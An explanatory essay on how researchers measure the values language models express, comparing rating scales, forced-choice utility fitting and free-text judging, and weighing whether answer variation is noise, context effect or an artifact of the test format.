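# Context dependence and measurement noise in the values language models express

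## Why one model gives different answers about its values

Companies train large language models to continue text, using a great deal of human writing, then train them further to answer questions and carry out tasks. The resulting models can fluently discuss honesty, equality or the worth of an animal's life. Researchers have given them personality inventories, opinion surveys and moral dilemmas to find out which values their answers favour, partly because a model that acts on someone's behalf will often have some choice in how to act. The same model may rank honesty above kindness in one conversation and below it in the next when its assigned character, its task or just the wording of the question changes.

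Researchers disagree about what this variation means. Some treat it as measurement error around a stable value, much as a bathroom scale gives slightly different readings of the same weight. Others hold that a model has several real perspectives and that which one it expresses depends on the situation. Still others doubt that the answers reflect any underlying value and think the questionnaire produces them. Distinguishing between two terms leaves the question open. An *expressed value* is what a model's answers or choices favour in a given test, with no claim about what produces them. The term *disposition* goes further and means a lasting tendency to answer or act in a certain way under certain conditions.

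### Three ways to measure expressed values

Rating-scale questionnaires come from human psychology. The model reads a statement and picks a number, usually from 1 to 5. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave two of them, the Big Five Inventory of personality and the Short Dark Triad, to 13 small models with publicly available weights. These tests cover personality traits, but the technique is the same for values. The researchers read the probability each model assigned to each of the five options at the point where the answer belonged, rather than letting it write an answer. This gives a whole distribution from one prompt, which distinguishes a model that is certain of 3 from one that splits evenly between 2 and 4. A known weakness, which Schwager and colleagues acknowledge, is that these probabilities can differ from what a model writes when it answers freely.

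Ratings are also comparable only if a 4 means the same thing each time. Forced choices avoid this problem. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as a reply. Each pair appeared in both orders, so a model that always picks "A" chooses each outcome half the time, which counts as no preference. 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so a program chose the comparisons likely to be most informative.

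Choices yield only wins and losses. To turn them into numbers, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It gives each outcome a utility, a number for how strongly the model prefers it, and lets that number wobble. At every comparison the utility comes afresh from a bell-shaped (normal) distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and the outcome with the higher draw wins. The chance that x beats y is then:

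P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Here Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. If x has mean 1, y has mean 0 and both have variance 1, x should win about 76% of the time. To fit the model, a computer searches for the means and variances whose predicted percentages come closest to the observed ones. Adding the same amount to every mean leaves the predictions unchanged, so to compare two fits, an analyst has to set the mean of one outcome to zero in both. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) uses "no change" as that outcome.

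A good fit means that one ranking, with some inconsistency, can summarise the choices. Because σ² absorbs inconsistency from any source, a reversal caused by the order of the options looks the same in the fitted model as one caused by chance. To see how the surrounding task matters, Trhlik and colleagues fitted a separate set of utilities for each of four writing tasks and another for the question on its own.

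Both methods confine the model to a number or a letter. The third lets it write freely, and a judge (a person, a trained classifier or a second language model) scores the text for the trait or value of interest. In a side experiment, Trhlik and colleagues collected 2,500 texts from each of nine models and scored them for six emotions and the Big Five traits. Free text comes closest to ordinary use, but the judge adds variation. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, broke down the uncertainty in the average score of a safety benchmark, with three language models judging 141 items. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of that uncertainty, and their disagreement over particular items for another 16.7%. The average effect of prompt phrasing accounted for under 0.5%, but differences in how phrasing affected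 each judge accounted for 12.4%.

An automated judge's errors can also lean in one direction. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (Żatuchin, 2026) examined a classifier's scores for 12,933 answers about brands in eight languages. English answers made up an eighth of the total but received 591 of the 668 negative scores. English was the only one of the eight languages in the classifier's documented sentiment training. We cannot tell from the scores alone whether the English answers were harsher or the classifier works differently on English.

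### One question, sixteen answers

Suppose a researcher asks one model how far it agrees, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely), that a painful truth is better than a comforting falsehood. She asks in two settings. In one, the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions, placed before the conversation) assigns the model to a newspaper's fact-checking desk. In the other, the model helps a hospice volunteer write to families. She phrases the question two ways in each setting and runs every prompt four times. All the answers in this table are invented.

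| Setting | Phrasing | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking desk | A: "A painful truth is better than a comforting falsehood." | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Fact-checking desk | B: "It is better to hear something true that hurts than something false that comforts." | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4.0 |
| Hospice | A | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Hospice | B | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |

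Differences along a row are *sampling variation*, the change in answers when exactly the same prompt runs again. A model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly this choice favours the most likely piece. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely piece, so a row would mostly repeat one number. Messing points out that this hides the spread without removing it, since the underlying probabilities may be nearly even. Temperature zero also doesn't guarantee identical output. Messing cites tests in which the computing infrastructure alone made accuracy vary, with standard deviations of up to nine percentage points.

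A researcher who runs each prompt once cannot see sampling variation and will attribute it to whatever she changed between prompts. If she had used only run 4 at the fact-checking desk, she would have concluded that phrasing B raises agreement, although mean agreement was lower with phrasing B. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) compares this mistake to the "fixed-effect fallacy" of experimental psychology, in which an analyst treats a source of random variation, such as the choice of stimuli, as fixed.

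*Wording variation* is the change in answers when someone rephrases, reorders or reformats a question without changing its meaning. Examples are the gap between phrasings A and B within one setting and any shift from labelling the options A to E instead of 1 to 5. Researchers have to assume that the meaning stays the same because, as Schwager and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can verify it exhaustively. They wrote or borrowed five variants of each part of their prompts, choosing ones that researchers might realistically use.

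*Context* is anything around the question that could give a reason to answer differently, such as a task, an audience, a topic, a system prompt or a *persona*. A persona is a character with recognisable traits and values that a model plays, whether or not it was told to. Someone who writes to grieving families has reasons to be gentle that a fact-checker lacks. Trhlik and colleagues make much the same distinction, separating tasks such as writing a news article or a Reddit post from paraphrase, option order and temperature. They also warn that their models reasoned about the bare question, with no task around it, in a formal, heavily hedged, essay-like manner. The bare question is therefore another context rather than a neutral baseline.

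Some prompt changes could count as either a change of wording or a change of context. Suppose the developer of the fact-checking tool replaces "You are an assistant" with "You are a warm and friendly assistant", and agreement drops by half a point. This could be a change of wording, since the task, the reader and the facts are the same and the developer only wanted a nicer tone. It could also be a change of context, since warmth is a trait and a warm person has some reason to spare feelings. Current practice supports both readings. Messing counts prompts as equivalent if they measure the same thing and keep the task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring constant, which a change of tone arguably does. Schwager and colleagues think the test should pick up a different persona, and they count only a rewording of the same persona as an artifact.

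Under the definition of context, a friendlier prompt counts as context if it supplies a reason to answer that particular question differently, and as mere wording if it doesn't. It plausibly supplies a reason when the question is about painful truths, but it does not when the choice is between curing a disease and starting a nuclear war. This is a judgement, and a researcher should make it before she sees the results. She can also write five versions of the friendly prompt and five of the plain one. A shift common to all the friendly versions then suggests an effect of friendliness, and scatter among them suggests an effect of phrasing. With only one version of each, she has the problem that *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) lists as prompt confounding, where the conditions under comparison also differ in wording, length or system prompt.

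### The measurement equation

The sixteen answers fit a simple piece of accounting:

answer = overall level + context effect + wording effect within context + sampling error

The *overall level* is the average of all the answers, here 3.25. The *context effect* is the average for one setting minus the overall level. The fact-checking desk averages 4.25 and the hospice 2.25, so their effects are +1 and −1. The *wording effect within context* is the average for one phrasing in a setting minus that setting's average. It is defined within context because a phrasing can have different effects in different settings. Phrasing A adds 0.25 at the fact-checking desk and subtracts 0.25 in the hospice. *Sampling error* is the difference between a single run's answer and the average for that phrasing in that setting. The first answer in the table is the sum of these four terms, 5 = 3.25 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.5.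 Free text would need another term for the judge.

Averaging over more phrasings and more runs shrinks the last two terms, because their variations cancel out, but it does not reduce the context effect. The equation also does not imply that the overall level reflects a disposition, since any sixteen numbers have an average, including the results of sixteen throws of a die.

### Random and fixed facets

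The equation does not determine which of its terms count as error. Psychologists faced the same problem with their own tests. In *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*, Cronbach, Gleser and colleagues (1972) set out generalizability theory, which replaces the older model of one true score plus one kind of random error. A *facet* is one source of variation in a measurement design, such as raters, essay topics or occasions, or, for language models, wording or context. In a passage quoted by Shavelson and Webb (1981) in *Generalizability Theory*, Cronbach and colleagues observe that the score used for a decision is only one of many that would have served equally well. The ideal would be the average of all these scores, which they call the universe score. People with different purposes will accept different observations, so the same test can have several universe scores.

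A facet is *random* when the researcher wants to generalise from the conditions in the study to a larger set, and *fixed* when she is interested only in those conditions. *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992) describes a hypothetical writing test in which each student writes on three topics and two raters mark every essay. If an investigator wants to know how well the students write in general, topics are random, and a student doing better on one topic than on another adds to the error. If she wants to know only how well they write on these three topics, topics are fixed. The reliability coefficient is the share of the variance in students' relative standing that reflects their universe scores. For the same essays and marks, it is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.09) = 0.74 when topics are random and 0.30/(0.30 + 0.04) = 0.88 when they are fixed, because the variance of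 0.05 due to students doing better on some topics than on others moves from the error to the quantity measured.

The same thing happens with the invented table. A researcher who claims that the model prefers painful truths across all contexts has to treat context as random. Her estimate is 3.25, with a standard error (roughly, how far off the estimate is likely to be) of 1.0, because her two settings lie two points apart. A colleague who makes a claim about the fact-checking desk alone gets 4.25, with a standard error of 0.25 that reflects only wording and sampling. He can report with fair precision that the model is candid as a fact-checker without contradicting her middling, much noisier score for all contexts. A real study would need far more than two settings and two phrasings, but the same logic would apply.

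Narrowing the claim limits what can be inferred. Brennan's second investigator can infer nothing about other topics, and someone who fixed every facet would have no error by definition, which Brennan regards as nonsensical. Averaging can hide differences between conditions. Shavelson and Webb discuss a study that observed teachers in reading and mathematics lessons and averaged the two, although teachers behave quite differently in them. A school principal might want that average, but for someone studying how teachers teach, it may describe neither lesson. They recommend reporting each condition separately as well as the average, and letting the user choose.

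It is also doubtful whether context can be treated as random. Jane Loevinger objected in 1965 that test-makers choose items by expert judgment rather than sampling them from a catalogue. Shavelson and Webb answer that random sampling is not strictly necessary if the conditions in a study could be exchanged for others outside it. That is plausible for paraphrases but much less so for contexts, because nobody has a catalogue of the situations in which people use a model, and a hospice is no substitute for a newsroom. The choice of conditions can also change the results substantially. In Żatuchin's brand data, language accounted for 26.49% of the variance in scores when all eight languages were included, but 5.07% when English was excluded. Any estimate of how much context explains a model's answers therefore depends partly on which contexts the researchers chose.

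So part of the dispute over models' values is about which claim is being made. Variation between contexts is error when the claim is about the model across all contexts, but part of what is measured when the claim is about one context. Only data can show whether context effects exceed the *noise floor*, the size of difference that wording and sampling variation alone would produce in a given design. If rephrasing moved the answers by two points within each setting, the claim about one context would fail along with the general claim. Data are also needed to show whether the fact-checking answers carry over to a different kind of test, and whether the shifts between settings are regular enough to predict the answer in an untested setting.

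The choice of claim matters most when someone tries to change a model. An *edit* is a change to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or activations (the numbers it computes as it runs) that is meant to alter a trait or value. For example, Mazeika and colleagues modified a model so that its utilities would reflect the values of a citizen assembly. *Spillover* is a change in a trait or value that the edit did not target. Researchers measure an edit's intended effect and its spillover by comparing the values the model expresses before and after the edit, so both measurements depend on what counts as error. If an edit raises candour at the fact-checking desk and lowers it equally in the hospice, the average stays the same even though candour has changed in both contexts. Similarly, an apparent spillover may be a real change in one context or only the difference between two phrasings.

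## The case for noise around stable values

Researchers who regard a model's changing answers as error around a stable value recommend the usual remedy for measurement error, which is to measure many times and take the average. Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos (2025) write in *The Ethics Engine* that ten versions of a question about authority may produce ten different answers, but the mean and spread of those answers reveal "a psychological center of gravity". Questionnaires for people work in much the same way. Someone may say in one item that he prefers strong leadership and in another that he values questioning authority, and only his total over many items indicates how authoritarian he is.

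Few researchers would dispute that variation from wording and sampling is error. The claim that variation between contexts is also error is more contentious, and Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos do not make it. A model may answer one way as a progressive activist and another way as a social conservative, and they want to measure that difference rather than average it away.

### How averaging raises reliability

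Suppose a researcher wants to rank twenty models by how much they value candour, and she scores each model on a single prompt. The scores differ partly because the models have stable differences, with variance T, and partly because of error, with variance E. The reliability of one prompt is r = T/(T + E). If the errors on different prompts are independent, averaging k prompts leaves T unchanged and divides E by k. The reliability of the average is then:

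r_k = T / (T + E/k) = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Charles Spearman and William Brown each published this formula in 1910, and it is named after both. If T is 0.4 and E is 0.6, one prompt has a reliability of 0.4. Averaging six prompts cuts the error variance to 0.1, so the reliability becomes 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Prompts that each measure mostly error can therefore produce a fairly reliable average. The gains diminish quickly, since it takes 14 prompts to reach 0.9.

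Messing found similarly diminishing returns in a safety benchmark. Three prompts and three judges reduced the projected standard error by 49%, compared with one of each, at nine times the cost. Five prompts, three judges and eight repeats of every call cost 120 times as much and reduced it by only another 5%.

The formula shows how a stable value can produce inconsistent answers. If two phrasings measured the same value with a lot of error, models' scores on them could correlate at only 0.4, so a critic can't rule out a stable value by pointing to a correlation that low.

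### The precedent in personality psychology

Psychologists had a similar argument about people. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel reviewed studies that measured the same trait in different situations and reported that the correlations rarely exceeded about 0.30. For example, in tests of schoolchildren's honesty from the 1920s, a child who cheated in one situation often behaved honestly in another. Mischel concluded that behaviour depends on the situation far more than most theories of personality had assumed.

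Seymour Epstein replied in a series of papers that began with *The Stability of Behavior* in 1979. He argued that such low correlations came from comparing single acts, and that a single act, like a single test item, contains a great deal of error. In four studies he averaged people's scores over more and more occasions, and the correlations between these averages rose to high levels for recorded behaviour, self-ratings and ratings by others. The averaged behaviour was also reliably related to scores on personality questionnaires, while single acts mostly were not. Under the Spearman–Brown formula, which accounts for the rise, a correlation of 0.30 between single days implies one of 0.86 between averages of fourteen days.

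Epstein's reply works less well against the claim that situations matter. In 1982 Mischel and Philip Peake published a study of conscientiousness among college students, using measures such as class attendance and room tidiness. When they averaged repeated observations of one behaviour, it looked stable over time, but the correlations between different behaviours stayed low even after averaging, so a student who was reliably punctual could also be reliably untidy.

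Epstein's occasions came from his participants' own lives, so each average reflected the mix of situations that the person met. But a researcher who tests a language model writes the prompts herself, and they may not resemble the situations in which people use the model.

### Coherent choices in larger models

Mazeika and colleagues offer the most detailed evidence that averaging many answers from a model reveals something stable, though all the models they tested date from 2024 or earlier. In most experiments they ran each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1.0. The Thurstonian model treats the remaining inconsistency as random. If this is right, a single ranking of the outcomes should predict most of a language model's choices, including choices the analysts did not use to fit it.

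It did so increasingly well for more capable models, as measured by MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. The utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately, and the models favoured the same outcome more consistently when the options were swapped. Preference cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, also became rarer. If the answers had no order behind them and were like coin flips, a quarter of all triples would be cycles, because two of the eight possible results are cycles. For the largest models the rate fell below 1%.

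Mazeika and colleagues went beyond the forced choices in two other experiments. They trained linear probes, simple formulas that predict a quantity from a model's internal activations, to predict the utilities. In larger models, the probes predicted choices nearly as well as the directly fitted utilities. However, a probe can pick up anything correlated with utility, such as how pleasant an outcome sounds. They also asked the models open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. This is evidence that the ranking carries over to another format, although a sizeable minority of answers departed from it.

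Some of the inconsistency had a pattern. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. In both orders, it chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when the sum was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues infer that always answering "A" is how the model expresses indifference. They support this by showing that, across many models, the utilities fit much better when the analysis averages over both orders. A bias towards "A" is systematic, so repeating the same prompt would not remove it, and it cancels here only because the researchers asked every question in both orders.

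They also checked whether the utilities survive superficial changes, but they show results only for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The changes were:

- translation into six other languages;
- altered capitals, punctuation and spacing, and added typing errors;
- different phrasings of the question;
- different option labels, such as "Red" and "Blue" or "1" and "2";
- a long, unrelated software problem placed before the question.

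The utilities correlated strongly between versions, with randomly generated utilities as a baseline to show that high correlations don't arise automatically. The strong correlation is good evidence that wording made little difference to the overall ranking in these two models. But a correlation over hundreds of outcomes can hide reversals among close ones. The outcomes range from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, so two versions that agree about the extremes will correlate well even if they disagree about much in between.

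None of these checks gave the model a reason to change its preferences. The software problem added text to the prompt, but a bug in a plotting library has no bearing on whether to save a child from a terminal illness. Mazeika and colleagues did supply a reason when they told a model that it was a particular American politician and repeated the procedure, and the utilities changed. The model's utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while its utilities as Sanders and as Donald Trump correlated at 0.13. Random error around one ranking cannot produce that gap. An instruction to imitate someone is an extreme case, and Trhlik and colleagues looked for subtler shifts by refitting the utilities for each writing task.

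The paper's most striking claims also rest on aggregation. Mazeika and colleagues estimated from many choices that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They note that the same model may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked directly. On the noise view, the many choices deserve more trust than the denial. But if the model denies it every time, the denial is as repeatable as the choices, and the two methods have measured different things. A replication that let models declare indifference also failed to reproduce the pattern, so it is unclear how much of it comes from forcing a choice.

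### A stable centre that context moves

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 106 models, including some from 2025 and 2026. They took 242 questions from the World Values Survey, which polls people in many countries about their beliefs, and placed each question in 625 contexts. Each context combined four kinds of pressure (economic hardship, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy), each set to one of five strengths. This gives about 150,000 queries per model, roughly one for each question in each context. The researchers converted the models' answers, and those of about 95,000 human respondents, into scores on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include achievement, security and benevolence.

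The researchers describe a model's answers as swinging around a stable centre that resists correction. Their direct evidence for the swing, though, comes from a different kind of task, in which GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 predicted which emoji belonged with a social media post. Each model answered five times per post at a temperature of 0.2, and more than half of the posts received inconsistent answers. To show that the answers had a centre, the researchers measured how often a model repeated its most frequent answer and subtracted how often it was correct. The difference was 0.39 for GPT-4o and 0.53 for DeepSeek-V3.

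This gap can't be negative, because the most frequent answer is at least as frequent as the correct one. A program that guessed at random among twenty emojis would have a gap of about 0.24. The observed gaps are larger, so the models seem to repeat particular wrong answers when given identical prompts. This doesn't show that a value stays the same when the wording or context changes.

Zhang and colleagues then compared each model's spread with that of human populations. Eleven of 21 representative models varied less than the least varied national group in the survey, which they take as a sign that models have a concentrated core of values. But the human spread measures how much people in one country differ from each other, while the model spread appears to measure how much a single model differs between contexts. If everyone in a country always gave the same answers as each other, the human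 spread would be zero, even if those answers changed with every situation. To find out whether a model is steadier than a person, researchers would have to test the same person in the same contexts.

The paper also proposes an account of where the variation comes from, with three factors. The *prior* is what training has built into the weights, the *environment* is the context supplied in the prompt, and *cognition* is any step-by-step reasoning before the answer. In its simplest form:

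expressed value = baseline + shift from context + shift from reasoning + residual

The baseline is the answer with an empty system prompt and no reasoning. Shifts from this baseline followed a clear pattern. Prompts about social norms significantly affected eight of the ten values, and prompts about hierarchy affected six. Power, stimulation and hedonism shifted most easily, while universalism (concern for all people and nature) and benevolence hardly shifted. For every value, a curve that allowed the effect to level off under stronger pressure explained more of the variation than a straight line. Reasoning reduced the models' overall sensitivity to context by about 12% but increased their sensitivity to prompts about risk by 13%.

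Zhang and colleagues support the idea of a stable baseline, but they conclude that contexts rearrange the values a model expresses and don't just add noise. The baseline is also less neutral than it sounds, because a question asked on its own is still a context.

Averaging over more contexts would not remove an error in their scoring. Five language models decided by majority vote which of Schwartz's values each survey question measures. For the question of how important friends are in a person's life, all five chose stimulation and conformity. Benevolence, which concerns the welfare of people close to us, seems a more natural choice. If the assignment is wrong, the same error affects all 625 contexts.

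### When averaging is legitimate

Averaging removes only the errors that cancel across the prompts in the sample. In the worked example, six prompts had a reliability of 0.8. Suppose all six are worded neutrally, with no task or persona, and that half of the stable variance of 0.4 comes from differences between models that hold in every context, and half from differences that appear only on neutral questions. The Spearman–Brown formula counts both halves as signal, because both recur in every neutral prompt. With six prompts, the differences that hold in every context account for 0.2/0.5, or 40%, of the variance in the averages. As more neutral prompts are added, reliability approaches 1, but that share never exceeds half. The researcher gets a precise estimate of the neutral answer, but she cannot tell from her data that the models would rank differently in other contexts.

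Messing makes the necessary condition explicit by assuming that prompt variants are *exchangeable*. Roughly, this means that nothing we know beforehand gives us a reason to expect a higher score from one variant than from another. One of Messing's own prompts did not meet this condition. Four variants of the instructions for MMLU gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and prompt differences contributed 2.7% of the uncertainty in the average score. Messing excluded a fifth variant, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter, because many responses broke off too early to score properly. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the contribution of prompts to 70%.

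The exchangeability condition matches the distinction between wording and context, because a change of context can give us a reason to expect a different answer. Five paraphrases of a question at the fact-checking desk can meet the condition. Prompts from the fact-checking desk and the hospice cannot be treated as paraphrases of each other, because even before seeing any answers, we expect a fact-checker to be blunter.

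A researcher can still average over contexts if she draws them at random from a defined population, such as the conversations people have with a particular product. The contexts are then exchangeable in the sense that any of them could have come up in any position in her sample. What she gains depends on where she spends her queries. In a simplified version of Messing's formula for the uncertainty of an average, each source of variance is divided by the number of times the design samples it:

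variance of the average = σ²(context)/C + σ²(wording)/(C·V) + σ²(sampling)/(C·V·R)

Here C is the number of contexts, V the number of phrasings in each context and R the number of runs of each prompt. In an invented example, the variances are 1 for context, 0.24 for wording and 0.48 for sampling, and the budget is 24 answers. With one context, six phrasings and four runs, the variance is 1 + 0.04 + 0.02 = 1.06, which gives a standard error of 1.03. With six contexts, one phrasing in each and four runs, the variance is 0.17 + 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.23, and the standard error falls to 0.48. A researcher who used only one context could not measure the variance between contexts, so she would report a standard error of 0.24 from the last two terms alone. That is correct for a claim about her one context, but for a claim about all contexts the standard error is 1.03, more than four times as large.

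More data can make this mistake worse. Messing simulated it with comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models. The simulation replaced the human votes with scores from three language model judges under five different prompts. The analysis then used one judge and one prompt to estimate the average over all the judges and prompts. Its 95% confidence intervals contained that average about as often as they should with 100 comparisons, but only 78% of the time with 2,000, because the extra comparisons narrowed the intervals around the result for that one judge and prompt.

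Neither of the large studies of values sampled its contexts from real use. Mazeika and colleagues mostly asked questions without added context. Zhang and colleagues weighted every combination of their four pressures equally, so their averages describe a model under that particular mix, and a different mix could change them.

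## The case that the test creates the values it reports

Some researchers doubt that averaging over prompts or measuring each context separately recovers a value. They think a model constructs its answer from whatever the test supplies, including the order of the options, the number of points on the scale and whether the model may decline to choose. A different format then produces a different "value", with no way to tell which format shows the real one.

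Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues made an early version of this argument in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024). They gave language models a popular political quiz and found that the models often answered differently when they could reply freely than when the prompt forced them to pick an option. Small changes in phrasing also altered the answers. Those models are now outdated, but later studies have made the same argument about newer ones.

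### Three assumptions about cultural values

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, examined the common claim that a model's values resemble those of one country more than another's. They identified three assumptions behind such claims:

- *Stability*: the resemblance is a property of the model, so it survives changes to the test that leave the meaning alone.
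- *Extrapolability*: a model that resembles a culture on a few issues will resemble it on others.
- *Steerability*: a prompt can reliably make a model express the outlook of a particular culture.

They tested five leading models of 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They set the temperature to zero and averaged three runs of each query, so sampling variation should explain little of what they found.

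To test stability, the researchers used 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had also answered, such as how important religion is in one's life. One version numbered the options from 1 for "very important" to 4 for "not at all important", and the other reversed the numbers. A model that replies "2" both times has called religion rather important and then not very important. The researchers also varied whether the model replied with an option's number or its full text. They converted all answers to a scale from 0 to 1 and found that the average shift often exceeded 0.114, the standard deviation between countries.

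On a four-point scale, 0.114 is only about a third of a step. Countries differ less than individuals do, so a fairly small format effect can exceed the differences between countries. Those differences are still the right benchmark for saying which country a model resembles.

Khan and colleagues then moved from questions about values to a hiring task. GPT-4o rewrote technology-sector cover letters into contrasting pairs, such as an individualist and a collectivist version of the same letter. There were 100 pairs for each of six cultural dimensions. The five models rated the letters while the researchers changed one feature of the test at a time.

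| Change to the test | Dimensions with a significant shift (p < 0.05) | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two letters or rating each one alone | 3 of 6 | 0.168 (indulgence or restraint) |
| A scale of 4, 5 or 6 points | 5 of 6 | 0.088 (indulgence or restraint) |
| Role of hiring manager, job applicant or career coach | 3 of 6 | 0.367 (long-term or short-term orientation) |
| Giving reasons before the rating, or none | 3 of 6 | 0.770 (long-term or short-term orientation) |

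The effects for scale and role measure the spread among three averages, while the others measure the difference between two, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Of the 24 combinations of change and dimension, 14 showed a significant shift. Ratings on power distance, the acceptance of unequal power, shifted only with the length of the scale.

The hiring manager in Khan and colleagues' study works for "an organization focused on improvement and progress", which is a reason to prefer a letter about long-term goals, and that dimension shifted most. This role is therefore a context rather than a wording variation, although Khan and colleagues describe the roles as trivial and say they should not affect a judgement of quality. The scale and the demand for reasons are better examples of format effects. Both can also change people's ratings, as Khan and colleagues acknowledge, but few would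 conclude that people have no values. Sensitivity to format becomes a serious objection when it is large compared with the differences a study claims to measure.

The test of extrapolability used a survey that scores countries on the same six dimensions. Khan and colleagues divided 65 countries among the five models, and each model answered as a typical person from each of its 13 countries. A program grouped the countries by their scores on all six dimensions, then by their scores on every smaller set of dimensions. Groups based on only a few dimensions matched the full grouping little better than chance. Survey data from real people in those countries gave the same result, so it is a reason not to generalise from a few issues, whether about people or models. It does not show that the test created the answers, because a model could have a stable view on each dimension even if its view on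 one did not predict its views on the others.

To test steerability, the researchers asked the models to answer the 180 opinion questions as someone from each of the 15 countries. They tried a plain instruction and a prompt that a program had optimised using examples of real answers. Under the plain instruction, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from the countries' answers as the countries' answers were from each other. The optimised prompt reduced the ratio to 1.94. Even with that prompt, people from a different country were therefore a better guide to a country's opinions than a model told to imitate it.

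Part of this gap may come from comparing single answers with national averages. Suppose one country averages 0.45 on a question and another 0.55. A model that must pick one of four options can only score 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. Each of these scores is further from both averages than the averages are from each other, so a real citizen of either country would also fail the test.

### When a model may decline to choose

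Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan and colleagues suspected that this depended on forcing a choice, and tested the idea in their last experiment. For every pair of the 11 countries in the original study, they asked GPT-4o whether it would rather save a person from one or the other. On a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, the model chose that option every time. On a four-point scale without that option, it favoured some countries over others, much as in the original study. Khan and colleagues conclude that a model's outputs are "largely constructed responses to specific elicitation paradigms".

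Khan and colleagues did not exactly replicate the study by Mazeika and colleagues. They averaged ratings, whereas the original study estimated how many lives in one country the model would trade for a life in another.

Mazeika and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism when they argued that GPT-4o expresses indifference by always answering "A". Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same with "B".

A habit of favouring one position cannot explain the new result. Khan and colleagues asked about each pair in both orders, so averaging would have cancelled out such a habit and left all the countries level on the four-point scale. Instead, GPT-4o leaned towards some countries, but only when it could not decline to choose.

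The lean may be no more than a tie-breaker. If a model has no preference but must choose, faint associations with a country's name could decide its answer. Alternatively, the preference may be real, and "no preference" may be the answer that training rewards. A manager can say in a survey that nationality doesn't matter and still pick applicants from one particular country whenever two are equally qualified. The unanimous neutral answers are consistent with both explanations.

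Varying the number of lives while keeping the neutral option would help to separate these explanations. If nationality is only a tie-breaker, the model should choose the option that saves more people, even when the difference is one person. If GPT-4o would really trade ten lives in one country for one in another, it should at least sometimes choose to save fewer people. A model that chose "no preference" between one life and ten would be using the neutral option to avoid the question.

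This case is the best evidence for the view that the format creates the value. Averaging the two formats would only weaken the ranking, by an amount that depends on how many questions of each kind the researcher included. Treating the format as a context doesn't help either, because a missing midpoint is no reason for a model to value anyone's life differently.

### Questionnaire answers and everyday replies

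A questionnaire can also shape the answers by making it obvious what it measures. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared the questionnaire scores of eight open-weight models with the replies those models were likely to give to everyday requests.

They took the replies from an existing collection of 104 real questions to chatbots and advice forums, with five possible replies to each. For that collection, 681 people had rated how closely the replies matched their own thinking and had also filled in questionnaires about their values and personality. A reply received the tag "benevolence", for example, if people who scored high on benevolence tended to identify with it. Song and colleagues then calculated how strongly each model favoured replies with a given tag:

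score for a value = average over questions of [ average of log P(reply) over the replies with that tag ]

Here P(reply) is the probability that the model would write exactly that reply. No model rated itself or was told that anyone was measuring a value.

Two questionnaires about the same values gave similar rankings of a model's values, with an average correlation of 0.74. Rankings from questionnaires and rankings from the model's replies correlated at only about 0.3 for values, and at 0.26 or 0.11 for personality traits, depending on the questionnaire. This correlation varied widely between models, from 0.72 for the larger Qwen 2.5 model to −0.08 for the smaller Qwen 3 model on the longer values questionnaire. Each ranking contains only ten values or five traits, so the figures for single models are rough.

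Researchers often cite consistency between questionnaire items as evidence of a stable disposition. In the longer values questionnaire, the value an item measures explained 53% of the variance in item scores, against 23% expected by chance. Among the everyday replies, the tags explained no more than chance. Song and colleagues suspected that the models recognised what the questionnaire items were about. An item about having a "forgiving nature" is more plainly about agreeableness than a reply about whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing. When the team asked the models which trait or value each text measured, the models were usually right about the questionnaire items but rarely about the replies.

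They then rewrote the items to hide the cues. For example, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". In the personality questionnaire, the share of variance that the traits explained fell in all eight models, from 49% to 24% overall. In the values questionnaire, it fell only from 53% to 43%, and it fell in only five of the eight models. Obvious cues therefore account for some of the consistency, but consistency stayed above chance in both questionnaires without them. The rewriting may also have changed what the items measure, since the new version of "is talkative" also describes someone tiresome.

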